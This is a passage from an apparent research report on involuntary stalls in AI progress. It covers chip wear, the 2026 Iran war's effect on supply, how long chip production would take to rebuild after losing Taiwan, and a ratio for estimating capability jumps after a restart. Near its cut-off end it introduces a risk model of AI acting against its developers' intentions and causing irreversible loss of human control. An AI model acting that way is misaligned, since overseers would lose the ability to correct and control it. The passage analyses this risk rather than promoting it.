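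If a constant 4 per cent of working chips failed each year, about 82 per cent would still work after five years without replacements. At 9 per cent, about 62 per cent would. On Gan's square-root assumption, even the higher failure rate would slow research by only about a fifth by then. Failures could become more common as chips age, so the estimates for later years are the least certain. The same compilation reports that cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years, and that Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, are still in full use after seven or eight. The write-off period is a poor guide to how long a chip physically lasts, because a company may retire a working chip when a newer one does the same job with less electricity, though it would keep the old chip during a shortage.

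Epoch AI can leave retired chips out of its count of the stock because new chips far outnumber them. After a factory loss, only wear would change the stock, and operators would have good reason to slow that wear. TrendForce reports that running chips less intensively would extend their lives, although cloud companies avoid this because they want to recover their costs quickly. Engineers could also take memory, power supplies and cables from dead servers to repair others.

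Repairs may be harder with newer equipment. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says that Nvidia's latest systems link the chips in a rack so closely that operators may have to manage the whole rack as a unit. One missing part could then leave many working chips idle. The guide also says that months of continuous training strain hardware beyond what ordinary data-centre equipment can take. Google sells GPU services and so has some interest in stressing the difficulty, but a shortage of specialist parts could plausibly make a rack fail early.

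### The Iran war and the closure of Hormuz

The 2026 war in Iran partly tested how the AI industry copes when war interrupts supplies. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined what would happen if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many months. The closure cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 per cent. Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, gets 30 to 40 per cent of its electricity from gas, as do Japan and South Korea.

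The analysis nevertheless predicted that chip production would continue, because electricity is a small part of a chip's cost. TSMC used about 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 and paid roughly $3 billion for it, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. Even at ten times the price, the bill would have been below 30 per cent of revenue, and TSMC's operating margin was above 50 per cent. The author thought that Taiwan would ration other industries' power first, and that the United States might supply gas if chip production were threatened.

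Helium was a tighter constraint. Fabs use it to cool silicon wafers, and about a third of the world's supply came from the Gulf. But chip makers could probably outbid other buyers, and South Korea said its reserves would last through June.

Existing data centres were also fairly safe from higher energy prices. Electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. A company that has already paid for its chips will keep running them at almost any likely price. New projects have thinner margins, and a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some of them. A lasting energy shock would therefore slow the growth of compute well before it reduced the existing stock. The United States, which has a disproportionate share of AI data centres, avoided most of the shock because it produces more gas than it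 uses.

The Gulf states faced direct damage as well. Iranian attacks hit Oracle and Amazon data centres that were not built for AI, and disrupted Amazon's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE, a very large site under construction for OpenAI. The author doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and worried more about funding. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and lost oil exports could reduce that. But total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, so other investors could cover much of the gap.

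Chip shipments later in the year fit the prediction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the second. The combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, partly because the newer chips were more powerful. A serious interruption at TSMC or the Korean memory makers would probably have prevented such a large increase.

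One supplier's shipments cannot show how many chips the industry would have made without the war, or what happened to planned data centres or Gulf investment. Chips take months to manufacture, so some of those shipped may have used materials bought before the closure. How severe the test was also depends on how long the strait stayed closed.

The industry's main protection was that it could outbid other buyers for scarce supplies. That would help in many distant wars and perhaps in a mild recession, but not in a blockade of Taiwan, when ships could not bring in the gas or take out the chips at any price.

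## How long rebuilding chip production would take

A war or blockade that stopped Taiwan's exports would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips at once. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that virtually all the chips needed for the leading AI models came from the island. How long the shortage lasted would depend on what else the war destroyed, because making an AI chip takes machines, materials and skills from several countries.

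### What goes into an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips. They pay foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. A design is a set of files, so it would survive a war as easily as model weights. But engineers fit each design to one foundry's manufacturing process, and would have to redo much of that work before another foundry could make the chip.

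In the fab, lithography machines print the circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Between exposures, other machines add, etch and clean material. According to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, an advanced chip now takes more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, and engineers have to transfer and check them at every new site.

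The wafer then goes to a packaging plant, where machines join the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. They would not escape a war over Taiwan entirely. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, mentioned that the company's 3-nanometre process also makes base dies, the bottom layer of a memory stack. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of process, and smaller numbers are newer.)

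Fabs also need a steady supply of power, chemicals and gases. TSMC said on the same call that it bought helium and hydrogen from suppliers in several regions, kept a reserve, and expected no near-term disruption from the war in Iran. A reserve helps when one supplier fails, but it would soon run out if a blockade stopped every ship.

Experienced engineers may be the hardest input to replace. TrendForce reports that TSMC planned to speed up its Arizona fabs by sending more people who knew how to fit out cleanrooms. Engineers from ASML and other suppliers also work alongside TSMC's staff. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a good part of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in what a few people know. If a war killed or trapped them, a government could not buy that knowledge elsewhere.

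### Capacity outside Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, as comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. TSMC has pledged $265 billion to its American sites, and it broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026).

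In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. The German technology site Hartware, in *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), reports that factories outside Taiwan might hold about 20 per cent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. Some of that overseas capacity would be of little use for AI, because TSMC's first Japanese fab and its German fab serve customers such as makers of cars and image sensors.

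Intel and Samsung also make advanced chips. Intel put its newest process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in late 2025. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post with uncertain figures, estimates that Intel's 18A line can make at most about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with about 90,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometre process by the end of 2026. This comparison understates TSMC's lead because it leaves out the company's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, which brought in 63 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 3 per cent for 2-nanometre chips.

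### How long TSMC took in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and started volume production there late in 2024, so the first fab took more than four years. Hartware reports that construction alone took up to three years.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how much work remains after a fab's building is finished. TSMC had completed construction by July 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). It planned to start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for commercial production, about two years after construction finished.

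Construction of the third fab began in April 2025, and Chen reports that its equipment should begin to arrive in September 2027, 29 months later. EMSNow reports that qualifying the production lines can take up to a year after installation, and longer for the most advanced chips. If qualification takes a year, production would begin in late 2028 at the earliest, about three and a half years after construction began.

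These dates fit the general estimates below, which come from the two TSMC calls and from an analysis of lead times by Epoch AI.

| Task | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Get new chipmaking machines delivered | 12 to 18 months | Epoch AI |
| Greatly expand an existing fab | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Build a new fab | 2 to 3 years | TSMC |
| Bring that fab up to high output | 1 to 2 further years | TSMC |
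| Build a new leading fab, including permits | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Develop a new process and bring it to high output | 5 to 7 years | TSMC |

Wei had a reason to stress long lead times, because analysts had asked him about new competitors. But his figures for how long it takes to build a fab agree with Epoch AI's and with how long it took in Arizona.

A government at war might push builders to work faster. It could waive permit requirements, which Epoch AI thinks could otherwise add years. The rest of the work is harder to speed up. American customers urged TSMC to hurry its second Arizona fab, and the company was making record profits and badly wanted the capacity, but it brought production forward by only about a year. A disaster might create more urgency than the AI boom has, but it would also leave builders with fewer experienced people and less reliable suppliers.

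### The slowest missing part

A factory with enough wafers for 100 chips, memory for 80 and packaging for 10 can finish only 10 chips, and more wafers would not help. Production therefore recovers only when the last missing part arrives.

Packaging was the clearest example in 2026. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”* reports that TSMC still sent much of its Arizona output to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC aims to have its own advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029, and the American company Amkor hopes to open a plant there in early 2028. If Taiwan had been lost at the end of 2026, the Arizona fab could have kept making wafers, but it would have struggled to turn them into finished AI chips for a year or more. Intel might have packaged some of them using its rival method, but its plants would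 have needed time to adapt to TSMC's chips.

Delay is also more likely because chip production has many requirements. An AI chip needs a suitable design, lithography machines, a fab, memory, packaging, power, chemicals and experienced engineers. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready by a planned date, the chance of all eight being ready would be 43 per cent. Delays would often share a cause, such as a closed port, so this calculation is too simple. Still, an estimate of recovery time based only on how long a fab takes to build will usually be too short.

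Waiting for one part of the supply chain can create a small hardware overhang. If a fab makes wafers for a year while the packaging plant is still being built, the plant can process the stored wafers as well as new ones once it opens. For a time, it may finish chips faster than the fab makes them. The plant's capacity limits this burst, and it would take a year or more to reach full output. A manufacturer might also avoid building up the stockpile. Wei told analysts that TSMC checks on the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage.

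### Estimates of the setback from losing Taiwan

Published estimates of the setback vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines* cites a report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor output falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Other forecasters expect that losing TSMC would delay advanced AI by a few years.

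Much of this disagreement is about what recovery means. A rival might match TSMC's technology in twenty months and still produce far fewer chips. The 15-year figure is for total production of all kinds of microprocessors. The forecasts of a few years are for the arrival of advanced AI, which also depends on algorithms and on the chips already in data centres. For the same reason, the strike model's delays of one to five years are not estimates of how long fabs take to rebuild.

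Those who expect a short setback point out that Samsung may be only about one generation behind TSMC, and Intel about two. Samsung made many of Nvidia's gaming chips as recently as 2022. The gap in technology does seem fairly unimportant. TSMC expects its next generation, A14, to run 10 to 15 per cent faster than its 2-nanometre process at the same power and fit nearly 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area. Two steps of that size would give a chip at most about 1.9 times the performance, which is equivalent to about seven months of growth in the world's stock of AI compute at the 2025 rate.

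The gap in capacity is much larger. To replace TSMC as Nvidia's supplier, Samsung would first have to free some of its production lines from existing contracts. Nvidia's engineers would have to adapt their designs to Samsung's process, and the two companies would have to make new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and fix the faults that appear in early production. Samsung would then need more fabs. Wei thinks that changing foundry takes about five years from choosing the technology to volume production. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and a customer with no foundry at all would take shortcuts, but these steps would still be necessary.

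The priority AI gets for scarce capacity also matters. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect Apple to outbid Nvidia. By the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 22 per cent. AI companies could now outbid other buyers more often, but there is less capacity left to take from them. If a surviving fab had the same mix of business and switched all its phone production to computing, its output of computing chips would rise by about a third. Intel and Samsung currently make fewer AI chips, so they would have more lines to switch.

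The 15-year estimate is reasonable only if the war destroys much more than the fabs. TSMC needed about four years to bring its first Arizona fab into production, but it had thousands of experienced staff in Taiwan and a working network of suppliers. Without those people, a new fab might produce mostly faulty chips for years. Samsung and Intel also depend on materials from Taiwanese suppliers, so losing the whole island could interrupt production in Korea and the United States. But each new fab outside Taiwan makes such a long setback less likely. TSMC's Arizona operation already has about 3,500 trained workers, some of whom could train others.

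A fifth of normal production would also help AI developers a lot. If the stock of AI chips normally triples in a year, factories must make twice the existing stock each year, so a fifth of that output would raise the stock by 40 per cent. This assumes that the surviving fabs make their normal share of AI chips and that somebody can package them, so the estimate fits the late 2020s better than 2026.

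Restoring AI chip production to its prewar level would probably take about five years after a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs but spared ASML, the Korean memory makers and many Taiwanese engineers. Strict priority for AI might cut that to three or four years. If most of the engineers and local suppliers were also lost, ten years seems more plausible than five. China might recover on a different schedule. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese fabs less, although their chips are currently not very competitive. But if each side attacked the other's remaining fabs, the world might have very little advanced chip production left.

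### Whether production would return to its old trend

Output that has returned to its old level is still below its old trend, because it would have kept growing without the disaster. A standard way to analyze this is the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In the model, an economy invests a fixed share of its output in capital, such as machines and buildings, and a fixed share of its capital wears out each year. Technology and the workforce grow steadily, and in the long run capital grows at their combined rate.

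Suppose a war destroys some of the capital. If *q* is the remaining capital as a fraction of what the economy would have had, then

growth rate of capital = (g + δ)q^(α−1) − δ

Here g is the normal growth rate, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and α measures how strongly output depends on capital. When q is 1, capital grows at its normal rate g. When q is below 1, capital is scarce, so each machine adds more to output and the economy can build new machines faster than it loses old ones.

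If g is 3 per cent, δ is 5 per cent and α is one third, the growth rate of capital jumps from 3 to 7.7 per cent a year when an economy loses half its capital. The extra growth fades as capital becomes less scarce and reaches zero when q returns to 1, so the economy approaches its old path without overshooting it. After 13 years, capital would still be at only 74 per cent of that path.

Chip production could recover faster than that, because the industry wouldn't have to pay for new fabs out of its own reduced output. TSMC spent $101 billion on capital investment in the three years to 2025, which is small compared with what the world now invests in AI. If only factories were lost, investors and governments could probably find the money, and the supply of machines and people would limit the pace.

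To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Taiwan has 200 lithography machines, the rest of the world has 100, and the manufacturer delivers 60 a year. If a war destroys all the machines in Taiwan, the world gets back to 300 after 3.3 years. Without the war, it would have had 500 by then. As long as deliveries stay at 60 a year, the world remains 3.3 years behind its old path. If deliveries grow by 20 per cent a year, the delay shrinks to about a year and a half after five years.

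The earlier calculation about lost chips also applies to the machines that make them. As long as the machine makers survive, new machines eventually replace the lost ones. This takes longer than replacing chips, because the machines are slower to build and need finished buildings and trained staff before they can make anything. If a war also destroyed ASML's factory, recovery would have to start with the specialised suppliers that make its parts, and would take longer still.

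In Solow's model, production returns to its old trend because technology keeps improving whatever happens to the capital. A war in Taiwan could interrupt that improvement. TSMC develops its new processes there, and Wei says it prefers to keep its newest production close to the researchers. If a war scattered them, production would follow a lower trend. It could eventually grow as fast as before but remain behind permanently, or until other companies had made up the lost research. Each new process takes five to seven years, so even a short interruption could still affect production a decade later.

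Another reason to doubt a full return is that AI compute was not on a steady path before the disaster, since its recent growth came partly from companies spending far more each year. To catch up after five lost years, the industry would have to grow even faster than it did during the boom, when TSMC was adding capacity as fast as it could and still expected supply to be very tight through 2027. Percentage growth might be high in the first few years because production would start from a small base. But production would most likely regain roughly its old growth rate and stay several years behind its old trend.

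### Why large expansions come in steps

Investors may not want to rebuild everything at once even if they could. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI argues that companies will not suddenly expand compute by several orders of magnitude, because the cost is enormous and the return is uncertain. A company considering a thousandfold expansion would do better to expand tenfold, sell the resulting products, and then decide whether to continue, because it would lose far less if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

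Larger projects also take longer, so investors wait longer for each result. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, and can buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A project that needs its own data centre takes a year or more, and one that needs new fabs takes four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. On the mid-2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would move that to about 2035.

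The analysis forecast that compute growth would soon slow. So far that looks premature, since Epoch AI later estimated that the global stock of compute tripled in 2025. As a reason for doubt, Epoch AI itself mentions that the developer xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes up to two years. No foundry has built a leading fab with a similar speed-up.

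TSMC's behaviour fits the argument about steps quite well. In July 2026 the company announced another $100 billion for Arizona but declined to give a schedule because the pace would depend on the market. It raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, a cautious response to demand it called extremely strong. Wei said he discounts customers' forecasts because their total is higher than he can believe.

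A war would change the part of Epoch AI's argument that concerns investors' expected returns, but the lead times would still apply. Chips would be scarce and very expensive afterward, and governments might guarantee sales, so investors could be fairly sure of selling what they made. But they would worry that the war might resume and destroy the new fab, or that peace might bring back Taiwanese production and make chip prices fall sharply.

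### How compute would return in each case

If a halt did not destroy data centres or fabs, compute could return suddenly, because most idle data centres could restart within weeks. Their owners would have more chips than before only if the fabs had kept producing them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, TSMC met very strong demand by planning to invest $100 billion over three years, and it built much of its first Arizona fab in those years. If a worse pandemic stopped frontier training but left the fabs running, unused chips could pile up much as they would in a voluntary pause. In an economic collapse, foundries would lose orders and cancel new fabs. Existing compute would still come back quickly, but growth would have to wait for new orders and later for new fabs.

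After a factory loss there would be no idle chips to switch on, so growth would depend on new production. Intel, Samsung and TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan could move some production to AI chips within a year or two, if there were enough packaging capacity. Expanded fabs would add more after about two years, and new fabs after four or five. Supply would rise fairly gradually, because each plant would take a year or more to reach full output. The main exception is a blockade that ended peacefully. If the fabs and their staff were unharmed, production might restart within months, and any finished chips stuck in Taiwan could leave on the first ships.

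Recovery would be slowest after general destruction. The few chips from surviving fabs might go first to hospitals, telephone networks and armies. Compute would come back one repaired site at a time, with long gaps whenever a missing electrical transformer or lithography part held up the next site.

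## Three kinds of stall worked through in numbers

Whether capability jumps after a stall depends on how much compute returns, how far methods have improved and which models have survived. No published model appears to combine all three for an involuntary stall, but a simple ratio can:

R = C × A / M

C is the compute developers can use when frontier training resumes, A is algorithmic efficiency, and M is the effective compute behind the best model that still exists. All three equal 1 on the day of the catastrophe. C × A is the effective compute of the first full-scale training run, one that uses the same share of a developer's compute as frontier runs did before the catastrophe. If the old frontier model survives and nobody trains a better one, M stays at 1, and the first full-scale run passes the old frontier whenever R is above 1.

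The cases below assume that in normal times compute multiplies by 4 each year and algorithmic efficiency by 3, so effective compute multiplies by 12. The compute figure matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the algorithmic figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. An R of 12 therefore equals one year of progress at the old pace, and an R of 144 equals two. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so after a year of progress models could do tasks about 3.3 times as long.

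### A two-year halt

Suppose a pandemic stops frontier training for two years. Chip factories keep working with fewer orders and fewer staff, so compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, and C reaches 4. Researchers improve their methods at half the normal rate, a factor of about 1.7 a year, so A reaches 3. R is 4 × 3 = 12, which equals one year of progress at the old pace, so developers recover one of the two lost years when they restart.

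Without the pandemic, effective compute would have grown 144-fold. R would be 144 if developers returned fully to the underlying curve, as in one of the two models AI Impacts describes, and 1 if progress resumed at its old rate. Measured in years, this case falls exactly halfway between those two outcomes.

Halving both growth rates together is reasonable. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency too. They add that this still holds when the model includes human researchers, provided that growth in the number of researchers also slows. A pandemic would probably slow both.

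An economic collapse could leave a much smaller overhang. If nobody bought new chips and methods improved at only 15 per cent of the normal rate, C would be 1 and A about 1.4. R would then be about 1.4, which is less than two months of progress at the old pace. The chips and factories are intact in both cases, so most of the difference comes from whether anyone kept buying new chips.

The year of progress would take months to arrive. The main training run for a frontier model takes about three months, and developers would first have to choose which new methods to include, though nobody would have tested them at full size. If half the algorithmic gain, measured in years of progress, disappeared in a large run, A would be 1.7 and R about 7, equivalent to nine months of progress. A fourfold increase in the size of the largest run is also a big step for a team that has not trained a frontier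 model for two years, though developers took steps that big every year before the halt.

Longer halts are harder to judge. At the same rates, each further year adds six months to the jump, so a five-year halt would give an R of about 500, or two and a half years of progress. But C would be 32, so a developer would be attempting a run 32 times as large as any it had done. AI Impacts' point that a very large run goes better after a somewhat smaller one matters much more at this scale. Developers would probably use up the overhang in two or three steps, each needing months of preparation.

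R also leaves out the number of copies a developer can run, which is the older meaning of hardware overhang. With four times the compute, a developer could run four times as many copies of the old model on the first day. The number might be higher, because Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents recently grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

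### A loss of chip factories

After a factory loss, R stays close to 1 however long the shortage lasts, because developers keep training on the surviving chips and M rises with each better model. Epoch AI notes in its discussion of a possible slowdown that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Suppose the shortage lasts five years. If 4 per cent of the chips fail each year, C falls to 0.82. With research inputs otherwise constant, methods improve by a factor of 6.5 to 14, so effective compute rises to between 5 and 11 times its old level. But developers have already used it to train their latest models, so M has risen by the same factor and R is 1. Over the five years, the frontier advances roughly as far as it would have in 8 to 12 months at the old pace.

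A small gap opens between training runs. If a developer trains one frontier model a year, R climbs to about 2 by the end of the first year and then drops back to 1. By the fifth year, R climbs only to about 1.2 because new ideas are harder to find. Similar gaps occur in normal times too, and are usually larger.

The calculation assumes that a method gives the same gain at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. If they are right, researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could find methods whose full benefit appears only on larger clusters. A would then rise again as new chips arrived. Progress might exceed its old pace for a few years, but it would not jump, because chip production recovers gradually after a factory loss.

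Any jump is more likely at the start of the shortage. If a government gave one developer 90 per cent of the country's chips, that developer might have about seven times its old research compute within months. R would be 7, since methods would hardly have changed. That equals only about nine months of progress at the old pace, because progress normally comes from better methods as well as more compute.

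### Eight years after general destruction

A large war can affect every term in the formula except the methods people already know. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats war as one of many possible obstacles to advanced AI. It notes that war can destroy data centres and fabs, remove the demand that would pay for new ones, and redirect the surviving chips to the war effort.

Suppose that eight years after such a war, frontier developers have a tenth of the compute they had before, because the war destroyed 86 per cent of their chips, 4 per cent of the rest failed each year and nobody made replacements. Suppose also that researchers have improved their methods at a tenth of the normal rate. Then A is 3^0.8, or about 2.4, and R is 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24.

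The first full-scale run would therefore produce a model that, on the earlier trend, could do tasks only about half as long as the old frontier model could. Compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4.2 before developers could train a model as good as the one they had when the war began.

If compute and methods both returned to their old growth rates, that would take seven months. At half those rates, it would take 14 months. If the rebuilt industry added only a quarter to the stock of chips each year, and methods improved at a tenth of the normal rate, it would take more than four years. The last case seems closest to what a badly damaged country could manage at first.

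A developer could shorten the wait by giving a larger share of its compute to one run. Final training runs took an estimated 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer that used about 42 per cent on a single run could match the old frontier immediately, but it would have to give up many experiments that might have improved the model. If the old weights survive, it would have little reason to use so much compute on a model that is only equally good.

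R is higher if the best closed models are gone. Suppose the best surviving model is an open one that was eight months behind the frontier. M is then 0.19 instead of 1, and R rises from 0.24 to about 1.3. The first new model would be slightly better than anything people still had, but much weaker than the best model they had lost. This sudden improvement would be a recovery, with no capabilities that the world had not seen before. C × A therefore matters more than R for judging the danger of new capabilities.

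### Varying the inputs

The assumed growth rates are uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and one study found that algorithmic efficiency has grown two- to sixfold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

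Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a criticism that Ho and colleagues' total gain from 2012 to 2023 may be ten times too high, which would lower the yearly gain to about 2 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many AI tests on a common scale, compares models that reached the same level with different amounts of compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, in a range from 2 to 400. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because it rests on so few models.

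The table changes one assumption or one pair of growth rates at a time and keeps M at 1. During the halt, compute and methods advance at half their normal rates unless the row gives another figure.

| Assumption | R after a two-year halt | R eight years after general destruction | Growth in compute needed to retrain the old frontier after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case: compute grows 4 times a year and methods 3 times | 12 | 0.24 | 4.2 times |
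| Normal growth of 2.5 times in compute and 2 times in methods | 5 | 0.17 | 5.7 times |
| Normal growth of 5 times in compute and 6 times in methods | 30 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| Normal growth of 4 times in compute and 10 times in methods | 40 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| Half as much compute at the restart | 6 | 0.12 | 8.3 times |
| No progress in methods during the stall | 4 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| Methods improve at 30 per cent of the normal rate | 7.7 | 1.4 | None |

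In the halt, R is above 1 in every row. Changing the normal growth rates changes R, but the jump still equals one year of progress at the old pace. The size of the jump in years depends on how much of the normal work on chips and methods continued.

After general destruction, the result depends mainly on the pace of research. With a tenth of the compute, methods have to improve tenfold for the first full-scale run to match the old frontier. To do that in eight years, research has to proceed at a little more than a quarter of its normal rate if methods normally improve threefold a year, or an eighth if they normally improve tenfold. At a tenth of the normal rate, the same improvement would take 21 years in the threefold case.

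A pace of 30 per cent is near the top of what seems possible after general destruction, and it would have to last for eight years while ideas became harder to find. Even then, an R of 1.4 is less than two months of progress. Only the most extreme estimates give a large jump. If methods normally improved 400-fold a year, a tenth of that pace would give an R of about 12. But that would also mean a developer can normally match last year's best model with 0.25 per cent of its compute.

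Most errors in A probably make these figures too high, because some methods that work in small experiments would fail in large runs. But surviving AI models could do more of the research than they do now, especially if the war came several years from now.

### Research with a tenth of the compute

R compares two training runs and says little about the pace of research afterwards. For that, Gan's replay identity is more useful. It gives the share of compute that a late developer needs to follow its old path, and losing chips raises that share. If a developer keeps a fraction k of its compute and that compute then grows at rate G, the share it needs for research after τ months is

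x₀e^(−Gτ) / k

where x₀ is its old research share. With x₀ at one half and k at one tenth, the share on the first day is 5. The developer would need five times all the compute it has left just to do research at its old pace.

If compute doubled every six months from then on, the required share would fall to 1 after about 14 months. From that point, the developer could follow its old path 14 months late, but only by using every chip for capability research until the end of the climb. That would leave nothing for customers or safety research, which normally get 45 per cent and 5 per cent of the compute in Gan's scenario. To keep its old division of compute, the developer would have to wait 20 months instead of 14.

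In practice, a developer would not sit idle for those 14 months. Gan's equation can also describe a developer that puts all its remaining compute into capability research from the first day. Its research compute starts at a fifth of the old amount, so on the square-root assumption its research starts at 45 per cent of the old speed. The 18-month climb then takes 28 months. It takes 39 months if compute doubles only once a year, and 71 months if compute does not grow at all.

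Even with doubling every six months, this developer moves more slowly at every milestone than it would have on the old path, so there is no burst. At the last milestone it reaches only 80 per cent of its old speed. In the same equation, a developer that paused for a year while its chips accumulated moves faster than before at every milestone. The results differ because only the second developer has more research compute at the restart than when it stopped.

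The 14-month figure is probably too low for a real war, because doubling every six months requires working fabs and a great deal of money. The equation also assumes that AI models at the developer's old level are still helping with research, so it doesn't apply if the weights are gone.

### What could still cause a jump after destruction

General destruction could still end in a jump if chips came back before developers could use them for frontier training. Governments might, for example, take the first repaired data centres for other purposes and later release them all at once. Suppose total AI compute returns to its prewar level, but armies, hospitals and other public services hold 90 per cent of it. Frontier developers then have a tenth of their prewar compute, so their R is 0.24. If peace or a change of government returns the rest to them, C rises from 0.1 to 1 within weeks, and R rises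 to 2.4.

That is 11 months of progress at the old pace. The first seven would bring developers back to the old frontier, and the other four would take them past it. The jump would be larger if the government had built more compute than existed before the war, which it might do if it considered AI vital to its defence.

The government's chips would have to be suitable for training. Machines that run a telephone network would be of little use, but a cluster that runs AI models for an army could switch to training fairly easily. However, the army might use the cluster to train better models itself. M would then rise in secret, and a sudden public improvement after the war would partly come from the release of a model that already existed.

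A government could also create a smaller jump by pooling the surviving chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half. If a war destroyed 90 per cent of all AI chips and one developer then received 90 per cent of the rest, it would have 60 to 90 per cent of OpenAI's earlier compute. With A at 2.4, its R would be between 1.4 and 2.2, or two to four months of progress. These figures are upper limits, because no government controls all the world's chips and scattered clusters are hard to use as one.

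The reserve of chips outside frontier AI may also be shrinking. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and have about 80 per cent within five years. Giving them all the remaining chips would multiply their compute by five at the start of that period, but only by about 1.25 at the end. A catastrophe in the early 2030s might therefore leave governments with much less spare AI compute to release.

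A jump could also follow if frontier training stayed stopped after chip production recovered, which would make the involuntary stall much like a chosen pause. Governments that blamed AI for a war, or feared a rival's next model, might ban large training runs as part of a peace settlement. Investors might pay for chips to run existing models, which bring in money immediately, but refuse to fund a risky training run.

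Suppose chip production resumes in the eighth year, but nobody resumes frontier training for another four years. Compute doubles each year and methods improve at half the normal rate, as in the two-year halt. C rises from 0.1 to 1.6, A from 2.4 to about 22, and R reaches 35. When training restarted, nearly a year and a half of progress beyond the old frontier would be available. If developers had trained throughout those four years, they would have regained the old frontier after 14 months and made the remaining progress gradually.

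## Whether a fast restart would be more dangerous than uninterrupted progress

If a pandemic halted frontier training for two years, developers might make a year's worth of progress within months of restarting. Whether that is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year depends on where the danger comes from and what people learned during the pause.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

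In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan adds to the capability equation a model of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State hazard is the risk from keeping a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates each month because longer use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before. It accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Gan compares state hazard to the cold and thin air that mountaineers face each day at altitude, and step hazard to the risk of falling on each stretch they climb.

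The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

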